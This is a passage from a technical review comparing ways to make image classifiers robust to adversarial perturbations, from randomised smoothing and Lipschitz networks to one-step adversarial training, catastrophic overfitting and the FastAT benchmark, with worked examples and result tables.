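Here h is the length of the step. In the one-pixel example, the slope grows from 0.1 to 4.1 over a distance of 0.1, so this penalty would be large. It takes more computation than a gradient penalty, because the trainer has to compute two gradients and differentiate both again.

A local-linearity penalty measures the error of the first-order formula directly. If γ is the largest gap between the loss and its straight-line prediction anywhere in the permitted region, then

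$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta)\ \le\ L(x)+\epsilon\|g\|_1+\gamma$$

This inequality is exact, so a network with a small loss, a small gradient and a small γ at an image is robust there. But finding γ is another inner maximisation. A trainer can estimate it with a few attack steps, which brings attacks back into training, or with random points, which may miss the largest gap.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured linearity with a randomised test from Rocamora and colleagues. The test picks two random points near the image and a third point between them, then checks whether the loss at the third lies on a straight line between the losses at the other two. Using this test as a penalty requires three loss values and no second differentiation. The average squared error was about 190 times smaller in the gradient-penalised network than in the ordinary one, and the PGD-trained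 network's error was less than half that of the gradient-penalised network.

Applying the gradient penalty to randomly perturbed images seems to add little robustness. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues fine-tuned the network with the penalty on images with Gaussian noise, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 51.7% to 52.0%. Applying the penalty to attacked images reached 56.5%, but that run started from the PGD-trained network and had to compute attacks at every update.

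### Training on random noise

Random noise is an even simpler substitute for an attack. The trainer adds it to each image and trains the network to give the same label. For a linear score w·x, noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel typically changes the score by σ‖w‖₂, while an l-infinity attacker can change it by ε‖w‖₁. If all n weights have the same size and σ = ε, the attacker can change the score √n times as much as the noise typically does. That factor is 28 on MNIST, 55 on CIFAR-10 and 388 on ImageNet.

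Random noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.7, larger than the whole range of pixel values, to do as much damage as an attack of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Noise at any reasonable level almost never produces a change like the attacker's. This agrees with the MNIST result of Goodfellow and colleagues, where training with random ±ε noise barely reduced the error under FGSM.

Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, address a different problem, the computation needed to train on many noisy copies. They replace the copies with a formula. If a hidden unit's input has mean μ and standard deviation s under Gaussian noise, its average output after a ReLU is

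$$\mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{s}\right)+s\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ its density. With μ = 0 and s = 1, for example, the average output is 0.40, although the unit outputs 0 without noise. Alfadly and colleagues compute these averages for the first layer and run the rest of the network once on them, as if it were linear nearby. They then add the loss on the resulting scores to the ordinary loss. In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they report as much robustness to noise as from enlarging the training set 3 to 21 times with noisy copies, for one extra forward pass.

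This shortcut is useful for someone who expects noisy images, but it doesn't address attacks. For the usual convex losses, the loss on the average scores is never higher than the average loss under noise, which is lower than the loss an attacker can cause with changes of similar size. The regulariser therefore underestimates the worst-case loss.

### Randomised smoothing

Noise gives a robustness guarantee if the classifier uses it at test time as well as in training. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the test image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label.

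To see why this helps, suppose an image lies at distance R from a flat boundary between two classes. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and this part is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The share of copies on the correct side is therefore p = Φ(R/σ), which gives R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that a flat boundary is the worst case, so a similar formula holds for any network. If the top class has probability at least p_A under noise and every other class at most p_B, no l2 change shorter than

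$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)\ \ge\ \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the result of the vote.

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. This exceeds the usual l2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, but it gives much less protection under the l-infinity norm. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by ε produces an l2 change of ε√3072, so the guarantee covers ε only up to 0.64/55.4, or about 3/255.

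The classifier also has to estimate p_A from a limited number of copies. Even if all N copies agree, they prove only that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/N), if the user accepts a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. With σ = 0.5 this gives:

| Copies, all agreeing | Proven p_A | l2 radius | l-infinity radius on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 | 3.5/255 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 | 5.7/255 |
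| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 | 7.4/255 |

So even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies doesn't certify the usual 8/255. Stronger noise increases the radius for a given p_A, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise, which lowers p_A.

Training a network for smoothing takes little computation, since it only has to learn from noisy images, but certifying its predictions takes much more. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that each certified image requires thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes, which is why most published tests use at most 1,000 images. Certifying 100 test images with 10,000 noisy copies each takes a million forward passes. The attacks in ten-step PGD training add about as many passes, counting forward and backward, to one epoch on CIFAR-10. A prediction without a certificate needs fewer copies.

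### Networks with a bounded slope

A network can also give a certificate from a single forward pass if its designers know its Lipschitz constant C. This number limits how much the scores F can change anywhere:

$$\|F(x')-F(x)\|_2\le C\,\|x'-x\|_2$$

The attacker has to close the margin M between the highest score and the second highest. The most efficient way is to lower one and raise the other by M/2 each, which is an l2 change of M/√2 in the scores. The label therefore can't change within a radius of

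$$\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,C}$$

If C = 1 and the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.3, the radius is 0.6/√2 ≈ 0.42. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) treat the same idea for other norms. The certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a wrong answer can also be certified.

Every network made of ordinary layers without attention has a Lipschitz constant, but the usual estimate of it is very loose. A linear layer's constant is the most it can stretch any input, and multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound for the network. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 2 × 2 = 4. For ten such pairs the product is over a million,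 and the certified radius shrinks by the same factor.

Designers avoid this by using orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching or shrinking it. Each layer then has a constant of exactly 1, and so does the product. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain such matrices:

- A penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix pulls the weights W towards orthogonality, but they never quite reach it, so the constant isn't certain.
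- A formula can turn any matrix θ into an orthogonal one. The matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ always is, for instance, and in two dimensions it is simply a rotation. The trainer has to evaluate the formula and differentiate through it at every update, but can usually store the result for later use.
- The optimiser can start from an orthogonal matrix and multiply it by a small rotation at each update. Hu and colleagues do this with at most five extra matrix multiplications per update.

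A constant of C = 1 guarantees little robustness if the margins are tiny, so the loss has to enlarge them. For a target radius ε, the trainer can minimise max(0, √2ε − M), where M is now the correct class's score minus the highest other score. Like the worst-case loss for linear classifiers, this loss has a closed form and needs no attack, but it is only an upper bound on the true worst case.

Ordinary attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, which rules out standard transformers. Hu and colleagues instead mix information between positions by shifting some of the network's channels to neighbouring positions, which leaves all lengths unchanged. Their results on CIFAR-10, beside those they list for BRONet, a Lipschitz network from 2025, are:

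| Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified, l2 36/255 | Certified, l2 72/255 | Certified, l2 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet's layers, with generated images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

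Extra training images from a diffusion model helped much more than enlarging the network. Without those images, quadrupling LipNeXt's size raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii.

On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters certified 41.2% of test images at a radius of 36/255, with 57.0% clean accuracy. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, certified 37.6%, or 40.7% with generated images. LipNeXt's advantage is clearer at a radius of 1, where it certified 22.4% of images, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. Training the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt took the equivalent of 17.8 minutes per epoch on eight H100 GPUs, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet.

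Even the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 table, 108/255 (about 0.42), is below the usual l2 budget of 0.5. At 0.5, the best adversarially trained network in the comparison by Zimmermann and colleagues kept 82.32% accuracy under attack. The true gap may be smaller than 26 points, because certified accuracy is only a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

On CIFAR-10, a guarantee for an l2 radius of 108/255 covers an l-infinity radius of only about 2/255. On ImageNet, even an l2 radius of 1 covers only about 0.7/255, less than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. These networks therefore can't replace PGD training at 4/255, but they suit a user who needs certainty about small l2 changes and can't run thousands of passes per image.

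### Replacing the attack with an upper bound

PGD training minimizes a lower bound on the worst loss, while interval and convex methods compute an upper bound. If training makes the upper bound small, the worst loss must also be small, even though no attack was run to find it.

Interval bounds follow a range of possible values through the network. If the inputs to a layer have centres c and can move by up to r, the outputs of the layer Wx + b have

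$$\text{centre}=Wc+b,\qquad \text{radius}=|W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A unit with weights 1 and −2 and no bias, whose inputs are 0.5 and 0.2 and can each move by 0.1, has centre 0.1 and radius 0.3. Its value lies between −0.2 and 0.4, and after a ReLU between 0 and 0.4. At the last layer, the trainer takes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class, and computes the usual loss from these. This takes two matrix products per layer instead of one, so an update needs roughly twice the computation of ordinary training, however many steps an attack would have needed.

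Because this treats every unit's range as independent, the bounds widen quickly. In a layer with 256 inputs and a typical orthogonal weight matrix, each weight is about 1/16 in size and the radius grows about 13-fold. After three such layers it has grown about 2,000-fold, although none of them increases the l2 norm of a change. Training has to shrink the weights until the bounds are useful, which makes the network less able to fit the data.

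Convex bounds are tighter because they keep track of how the units depend on the same pixels. Linear layers stay exact, and only the ReLU needs an approximation. If its input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output lies in the triangle

$$\max(0,z)\ \le\ \text{output}\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

With l = −0.2 and u = 0.4, for example, the approximation allows any output from 0 to 0.13 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. For an l-infinity attacker, a linear program can then find the most by which a wrong class's score can exceed the correct class's under this approximation. For two identical units that stay switched on, this method correctly gives a difference of 0, while interval bounds allow other values.

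This method requires solving one such problem for each image and each wrong class, as well as computing ranges for all the hidden units. The trainer doesn't have to solve these problems exactly, since any feasible solution of the dual problem also gives a valid bound. Even so, Brau and colleagues consider convex bounds too slow for real-time certification. The certified MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests shows that strong l-infinity certificates are possible for digits. Classifying photographs usually requires deeper networks, in which the approximation errors accumulate over more layers.

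### Changing how trained units combine their inputs

Robustness reprogramming, which Hou and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, is a method for making an existing network less sensitive to changes in its input without changing its weights. An ordinary unit adds up the contributions aᵢxᵢ of its D inputs. This sum is D times their mean, so a few extreme contributions can change it a lot. The new unit instead uses approximately D times the median.

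With the seven contributions from the truncation example (−1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3), seven times the median is 7, and it stays at 7 when an attacker replaces the 3 with −100. To approximate the median, the network starts from the ordinary sum and repeatedly takes a weighted average:

$$z\ \leftarrow\ D\,\frac{\sum_i w_i\,a_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{|a_i x_i-z/D|}$$

Contributions far from the current average get little weight. A setting λ between 0 and 1 mixes the result with the ordinary sum, and λ = 1 gives the original network.

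Like truncation, the median version protects against large changes to a few inputs, but an l-infinity attacker makes small changes to all of them. If every contribution in the example falls by 0.5, the sum and the median version both fall by 3.5, so there is no obvious reason to expect much protection under the l-infinity norm.

The results without any tuning fit this. In the 2024 preprint, a small fully connected MNIST network's accuracy under FGSM rose from 2.6% to 50.0% at ε = 0.1, but reached only 14.3% at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a narrow ResNet-18 already kept 41.46% accuracy under attack at 8/255 before reprogramming, so its training had almost certainly included attacks. Setting λ to 0.9 lowered this to 40.03% and cut clean accuracy from 67.89% to 59.23%, and it improved accuracy under attack only at larger perturbation budgets.

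Hou and colleagues got much better results by tuning λ and the weights on attacked images, so the method no longer replaces adversarial training. A full-size ResNet-18 tuned this way reached 80.43% accuracy on clean images, 57.23% under 20-step PGD and 64.60% under AutoAttack. The last two figures are suspicious, because accuracy should rarely be seven points higher under AutoAttack than under plain PGD.

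Gradient masking is the likely explanation. Computing the weights wᵢ involves dividing by numbers that can be close to zero, which may make the gradients unstable. An adaptive attack could compute gradients with the ordinary sum in place of the weighted average, much as Zhang and colleagues attacked a copy of "Ensemble everything everywhere" without CrossMax. Until someone reports such a test, even the 57.23% may be far too high.

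### How the methods compare

| Method | Norm | Guarantee | Example result | Training | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 3 steps | l-infinity | none | 56.12% under AutoAttack, ImageNet, 4/255 | 3.9 times ordinary | 1 pass |
| Gradient penalty | l-infinity | none | 51.58% in the same test | 2.5 times ordinary | 1 pass |
| Noise training alone | none in particular | none | little protection against attacks | close to ordinary | 1 pass |
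| Randomised smoothing | l2 | holds with high probability | radius 0.64 at σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9 | close to ordinary | up to tens of thousands of passes |
| Lipschitz network | l2 | certain | 41.2% certified, ImageNet, 36/255 | no attacks, but special layers and often a large network | 1 pass |
| Interval bounds | l-infinity | certain | bounds widen quickly with depth | about twice ordinary | about 2 passes to certify |
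| Convex bounds | l-infinity or l2 | certain | tighter than intervals | a relaxed problem per image and wrong class | the same to certify |
| Reprogramming, tuned on attacks | l-infinity | none | 57.23% under PGD, CIFAR-10, 8/255, doubtful | a few epochs with attacks | several reweightings per layer |

The gradient penalty comes closest to replacing PGD training on photographs because it protects against the same kind of attack at the same perturbation budget. It takes five passes per update, compared with 22 for ten-step PGD training and eight for three-step, so it saves less computation when the baseline uses few attack steps. A user with an existing ReLU network would also have to change its activation function and retrain it.

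## Training against one-step attacks

Training on a one-step attack takes slightly less computation than a gradient penalty and is simpler, since it only replaces the PGD attack with FGSM. But a network can learn to resist the one-step attack without becoming robust to other attacks, as Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network did. Most of the methods below change the attack or the loss to prevent this. On small photographs, the best of them achieve nearly the robustness of PGD training in less than half the time.

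### From plain FGSM to reused perturbations

Plain FGSM training perturbs each batch once with FGSM and trains the network on the perturbed batch. Each update takes two passes, one for the attack and one for training, where a pass means a forward and a backward computation together.

Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, has no separate passes for the attack. A backward pass that runs all the way to the pixels also yields the gradient for the parameters, so one pass can serve both purposes:

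1. Take a batch of images x and start from the change δ left over from the previous batch.
2. Run the network forward on x + δ and backward, keeping the parameter gradient and the pixel gradient.
3. Update θ with the parameter gradient. Add ε times the sign of the pixel gradient to δ and clip δ to the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the same batch m times in all, then take the next batch.

When free training uses m = 8, the network sees each batch eight times in a row, so the trainer runs fewer epochs. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) used 10 epochs in *SORA*, or 80 passes per training image. That is more than the 60 passes an ordinary one-step method takes over 30 epochs, but fewer than the 330 that ten-step PGD training takes.

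FGSM-RS, from Wong and colleagues, starts each attack by changing every pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε. It then takes one signed gradient step of 1.25ε and clips the total change to between −ε and ε. If the step is positive, a pixel that starts at −0.5ε ends at 0.75ε, and one that starts at 0.5ε reaches 1.75ε and is clipped to ε. On average, a pixel ends up 0.86ε from its original value rather than the full ε, so the attack is more varied than FGSM but a little weaker.

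N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses more noise and doesn't clip. The random start lies between −2ε and 2ε and the step is ε, so the final change in the direction of the gradient ranges from −ε to 3ε. Half the pixels exceed the budget, which is allowed in training because the budget limits only the attacker at test time.

Gradient alignment, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, keeps the FGSM-RS attack and adds a penalty for curvature:

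$$\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big)$$

Here η is random noise within the budget. The penalty is zero when the gradient points the same way at both points, which is the condition a one-step attack relies on. But computing the penalty's gradient means differentiating the gradients again, which slows training. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) measured 5,612 seconds for a CIFAR-10 run with gradient alignment, against 1,902 for FGSM-RS. On Tiny-ImageNet it took 35,944 seconds, longer than PGD training.

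Other methods start from earlier perturbations. FGSM-PGI stores the perturbation it found for each training image and starts from it in a later epoch, so that one step per epoch adds up to something like a slow multi-step attack. FGSM-MEP, a version of this method, starts from a running average over past epochs and penalises the difference between the network's scores at the start and end of the step. The main drawback is storage. Storing one perturbation per image takes about 5 gigabytes for Tiny-ImageNet, and Pan and Yao measured a peak of 18.57 gigabytes for FGSM-PGI, compared with 4.56 for FGSM-RS. FGSM-UAP instead keeps a small set of shared perturbations and needs 4.58 gigabytes.

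Teymourian and colleagues compared several of these methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using the same 18-layer network:

| Training attack | Start | Step | Clipped to budget | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | the image | ε | not needed | 83.80% | 0.00% |
| Free, 8 repeats | previous change | ε | yes | 77.53% | 42.23% |
| FGSM-RS | noise up to ε | 1.25ε | yes | 82.61% | 42.48% |
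| Gradient alignment | noise up to ε | 1.25ε | yes | 82.40% | 42.49% |
| N-FGSM | noise up to 2ε | ε | no | 79.05% | 43.95% |
| PGD, 10 steps | noise up to ε | 2/255 | yes | 79.37% | 46.15% |

The random start isn't reliable, although it looks sufficient here. FGSM-RS fell to 0.00% robust accuracy both with a wider network on CIFAR-10 and with the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-100. N-FGSM reached 45.26% and 21.75% in those two settings, respectively.

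### What catastrophic overfitting looks like

The zeros come from catastrophic overfitting. Training runs normally for some time, then the network loses its robustness to multi-step attacks, often within one epoch, but still resists FGSM. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) observed this in plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 between epochs 19 and 21 with all three random seeds. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch. The steepest part of the fall took place within 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch.

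The training loss does not show when robustness collapses. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so by the second checkpoint the training attack no longer pushed inputs in a harmful direction.

Attacking a collapsed network with FGSM at several budgets gives a strange pattern. Teymourian and colleagues report these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

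| Network and attack | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM training, under FGSM | 38.17% | 91.33% | 58.07% | 49.33% | 41.18% |
| Plain FGSM training, under PGD | 0.19% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| N-FGSM training, under FGSM | 69.31% | 62.83% | 50.26% | 39.73% | 31.36% |
| N-FGSM training, under PGD | 69.08% | 61.35% | 44.31% | 27.94% | 14.21% |

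The collapsed network does far better against a change of 5/255 than against one of 3/255, although an attacker allowed the larger change could always choose the smaller one. The network has learned to handle steps of certain lengths but not the lengths in between. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting.

### Catching the collapse during training

The simplest safeguard is to attack a small held-out set with ten-step PGD after every epoch. Attacking 1,000 images takes about 10,000 passes, while one epoch of one-step training on CIFAR-10 takes about 98,000, so the check adds about a tenth to the computation for each epoch.

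The attack used to check for collapse must not be too weak. Pan found that accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose during the collapse, to as high as 86%. A trainer relying on such a check would wrongly conclude that the model was still robust.

Pan set the alarm for collapse at an 8-point fall in held-out PGD accuracy from its best value. In his runs with a more elaborate one-step method, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best during 600 healthy epochs, while the first bad epoch of every collapse was at least 9.6 points below. In one run, the 8-point alarm caught the collapse and the network finished with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a 10-point alarm, the first bad epoch of the same run went undetected and the network finished at 7.94%. These thresholds come from one method and mostly from CIFAR-10, so another setup needs its own.

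Teymourian and colleagues propose a signal that needs no extra passes. Each one-step update computes the pixel gradient at the starting point to build the attack. It then runs a backward pass at the attacked image, and extending that pass by one layer yields a second pixel gradient. The cosine between the two gradients measures how much the loss curves along the attack. In one run of plain FGSM training, the cosine began to drop around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. That is enough time for a program to react, but a person checking once per epoch would miss the warning.

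Neither check is complete. One of Pan's collapsed networks had 59.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD on the held-out images but only 25.6% under 50-step PGD on the test set. He concludes that the network had memorised the held-out distribution. But the two attacks differ in strength, so gradient masking may explain part of the gap. A longer attack on the held-out images would help show whether it does.

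### Why it happens

The oldest explanation is that the loss stops being roughly linear within the budget. FGSM can then overshoot, as in the earlier example of a pixel whose loss peaks after a move of 0.02. Training on the resulting harmless images teaches the network nothing about the region in between, so the loss there can become even less linear, which weakens the next attack further. Researchers have found that "abnormal" adversarial examples, whose loss is lower after the attack step than before it, become more common around the collapse. This explanation accounts well for the table of budgets, but less well for why the loss stops being roughly linear when it does.

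Pan looks at the weights instead. Alongside the network he kept a running average of its weights w:

$$\bar w\leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w+0.0005\,w$$

He then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the attack at each point. After the collapse, moving along this line changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the PGD accuracy. Nothing in the loss pushes the weights back, so he thinks training noise makes them drift out of the robust region. The averaged network kept 44% to 46% accuracy throughout the collapse.

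The flat path is less surprising given that the training loss comes from the one-step attack, which a collapsed network resists by definition. The average is robust partly because it lags behind the network, with 75 batches contributing less than 4% to it. In 4 of the benchmark's 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs, the average later collapsed too. On CIFAR-100, it did so in all nine cases that Pan could recover.

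When held-out accuracy falls far enough to trigger the alarm, Pan replaces the weights with their average and continues training. His base method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without this reset and in none of four with it. A reset at a fixed epoch, with no alarm, also rescued one of the failing runs. But resets did not rescue plain FGSM training, which ended at 38.34%, about what it reaches with averaging alone. Pan attributes this to a steady bias in the drift that pulls the average along with it. If so, random drift doesn't explain the collapse in the case where he measured it.

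In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a pattern in the training data so that the network gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. FGSM might create such a pattern by accident, because it uses the correct label to compute each change to an image. The change can therefore carry information about the label, and a network that learns to use this information no longer needs the original image. This would explain why a collapsed network can classify FGSM images more accurately than clean ones.

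To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues averaged the attack directions within each class and added a loss term that pushes individual attacks away from their class average. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.00% to 14.76% for FGSM-RS and from 0.08% to 22.19% for FGSM-MEP. They also retrained collapsed FGSM-RS networks on clean images for one epoch, as one might to remove a backdoor. This restored robustness, although they note that the collapse tends to come back.

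Some of Zhao and colleagues' own measurements fit the idea poorly. The changes for different classes were clearly separated in a stable network but overlapped almost completely in a collapsed one. If the changes carried strong class patterns, they should be easy to tell apart after the collapse. Zhao and colleagues answer that the patterns are only a small part of each change.

The two 2026 accounts also disagree about where the damage lies. Zhao and colleagues find unusually large weights in collapsed networks, suspect that these form the pathway for the trigger, and prevent the collapse by penalising them. Pan restored the 20% of changed weights that had moved most, but held-out PGD accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% originally. He concludes that the change is spread throughout the network. The experiments used different training methods and budgets, so each account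 could be right about the networks it studied.

A remedy's success is weak evidence for the theory behind it, because more noise, flatter gradients, smaller outlying weights and resets have all prevented the collapse in some setting, and they can't all have removed its single cause.

### SORA: a step that depends on the curvature

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, shortens the attack step when the loss bends. Let g be the gradient at the start, p = sign(g) the direction of the step, and g′ the gradient after a step of length α. Along p, the slope is ‖g‖₁ at the start and p·g′ at the end. If the loss is a parabola, its slope falls at a constant rate, so it reaches zero, and the loss peaks, at

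$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-\dfrac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}}$$

For example, if a step of 0.02 halves the slope, the peak lies at 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. If the slope doesn't fall, there is no peak, and SORA uses its maximum step of 2ε.

Computing α\* properly would take an extra pass for every batch. SORA instead fixes the numerator at 0.02 and uses a running average of the slope ratios that weight updates on earlier batches already produced, so each update still takes two passes. It then gives each pixel its own random step between 0 and α\*.

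| Dataset and network | SORA, clean | SORA, AutoAttack | N-FGSM, clean | N-FGSM, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 79.90% | 43.83% | 79.05% | 43.95% |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 54.74% | 21.56% | 53.43% | 21.75% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28 | 54.59% | 14.31% | 48.47% | 16.58% |
| ImageNet-100, PreActResNet-18 | 57.26% | 18.56% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| PathMNIST, PreActResNet-18 | 84.88% | 35.54% | 74.86% | 1.90% |

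On the two CIFAR datasets, SORA only ties with N-FGSM. This makes sense because on CIFAR-10 it used the maximum step almost all the time, leaving little of the method except random step lengths. Its large gain is on PathMNIST, a set of small microscope images of tissue, where most one-step methods collapse. Free training, the oldest method in the comparison, also avoided collapse there, with 31.62% robust accuracy, though its clean accuracy was 70.35%. The wide network on Tiny-ImageNet is an exception to Teymourian and colleagues' claim that SORA matches or beats the best one-step methods in every setting.

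The SORA paper also stresses that the method works with one set of settings on every dataset. N-FGSM can reach 37.08% accuracy under ten-step PGD on PathMNIST with half its usual step, but the same change lowers its CIFAR-10 result from 48.73% to 39.84%. Using the same settings everywhere is an advantage for someone with an unfamiliar dataset. But SORA is still sensitive to its settings. In a sweep on PathMNIST, its accuracy under the same attack ranged from 19.90% to 46.85%, and the published settings gave 45.56%.

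### The quadratic upper bound

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, leave the attack alone and change the loss. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the network's class scores, and its curvature is never more than 1/2. Let f be the scores on the clean image, f′ the scores on the attacked one, ŷ the clean class probabilities, and y the correct label written as a 1 and zeros. Then

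$$L(f')\ \le\ L(f)+(f'-f)\cdot(\hat y-y)+\tfrac14\|f'-f\|_2^2$$

and the trainer minimises the right-hand side. Suppose an attack changes the scores of two classes from (2, 0) to (1, 1), and the first class is correct. The three terms are 0.13, 0.24 and 0.50, which add up to 0.87, while the true loss on the attacked image is 0.69. The bound rewards correct answers on clean images and penalises any change in the scores, including changes that haven't yet caused a mistake.

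Despite its name, the method doesn't bound the worst case, because the inequality holds at the one image the attack found and doesn't cover the rest of the permitted region. It can make better use of a decent attack but can't make up for a bad one.

The results on CIFAR-10 fit this reading:

| Training attack | AutoAttack, usual loss | AutoAttack, upper bound | Hours, usual loss | Hours, upper bound |
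|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 43.34% | 38.48% | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| N-FGSM | 45.17% | 47.00% | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Gradient alignment | 45.75% | 47.33% | 3.02 | 3.27 |
| FGSM-PGI | 48.41% | 48.35% | 0.89 | 1.19 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 48.33% | 49.91% | 2.34 | 2.64 |

You and Lee blame the drop in accuracy with FGSM-RS on its poor attacks, which cause the new loss to smooth the network in uninformative directions. With N-FGSM, the bound adds 1.83 points and takes seven extra minutes. But it helps PGD training almost as much, so the gap between N-FGSM and PGD training shrinks only from 3.2 points to 2.9. A second version, which shifts gradually from the bound back to the usual loss, tends to keep more clean accuracy and gain less robustness.

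### The FastAT Benchmark

Papers on one-step training use different networks, schedules and tricks, so their results are hard to compare. In April 2026, Pan and Yao therefore reimplemented over twenty methods in one codebase and trained them under the same conditions: an 18-layer residual network, 100 epochs, only the original training images, and three random seeds. They kept the checkpoint with the best ten-step PGD accuracy on held-out images, then tested it with PGD, AutoAttack and an attack of their own. They also recorded training time and peak memory.

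The table lists CIFAR-10 results for perturbations of up to 8/255, with PGD training plus weight averaging as the reference. NuAT penalises differences between the scores for clean and attacked images across a batch. LIET removes label information during training, and FGSM-RS-CS adds a penalty to make the loss converge more smoothly.

| Method | AutoAttack | Seconds | Points lost | Seconds saved | Saved per point lost |
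|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 7,027 | | | |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 2,937 | 0.39 | 4,090 | 10,500 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 2,605 | 0.50 | 4,422 | 8,800 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 2,647 | 0.60 | 4,380 | 7,300 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64% | 1,824 | 1.85 | 5,203 | 2,800 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 1,941 | 2.72 | 5,086 | 1,900 |
| PGD without averaging | 44.33% | 6,954 | 6.16 | 73 | 12 |

The last column favours methods that lose almost nothing, and for those methods the figure depends heavily on chance. If NuAT's true loss were 0.2 points larger, its figure would fall from 10,500 to about 6,900. Starting from the fastest method and calculating the extra time per point gained is more informative. Going from FGSM-RS-CS to LIET gains 1.35 points in 781 extra seconds, or about 580 seconds per point, while going from LIET to PGD with averaging gains the last half point at about 8,800 seconds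 per point. N-FGSM is slower and less robust than FGSM-RS-CS here, though it is simpler.

### Do one-step methods match PGD training?

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or even surpass PGD training. This is clearly true when PGD training is run without weight averaging, since N-FGSM already beats it by more than three points. But that is a poor baseline, because Pan and Yao say they applied averaging to every method, yet they list PGD training both with and without it. If the one-step methods did use averaging, the fair comparison is with PGD training that also used it.

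The benchmark's unaveraged result of 44.33% is also low compared with another published figure. Ten-step PGD training on the same kind of network reached 48.33% in a paper by You and Lee, which does not mention averaging.

Against PGD with averaging, the results are closer. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
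| PGD with averaging | 82.36 / 50.49 | 57.62 / 26.90 | 48.07 / 19.77 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72 / 49.89 | 56.61 / 26.29 | 47.89 / 19.55 |
| LIET | 80.68 / 49.99 | 50.47 / 26.64 | 44.80 / 19.88 |
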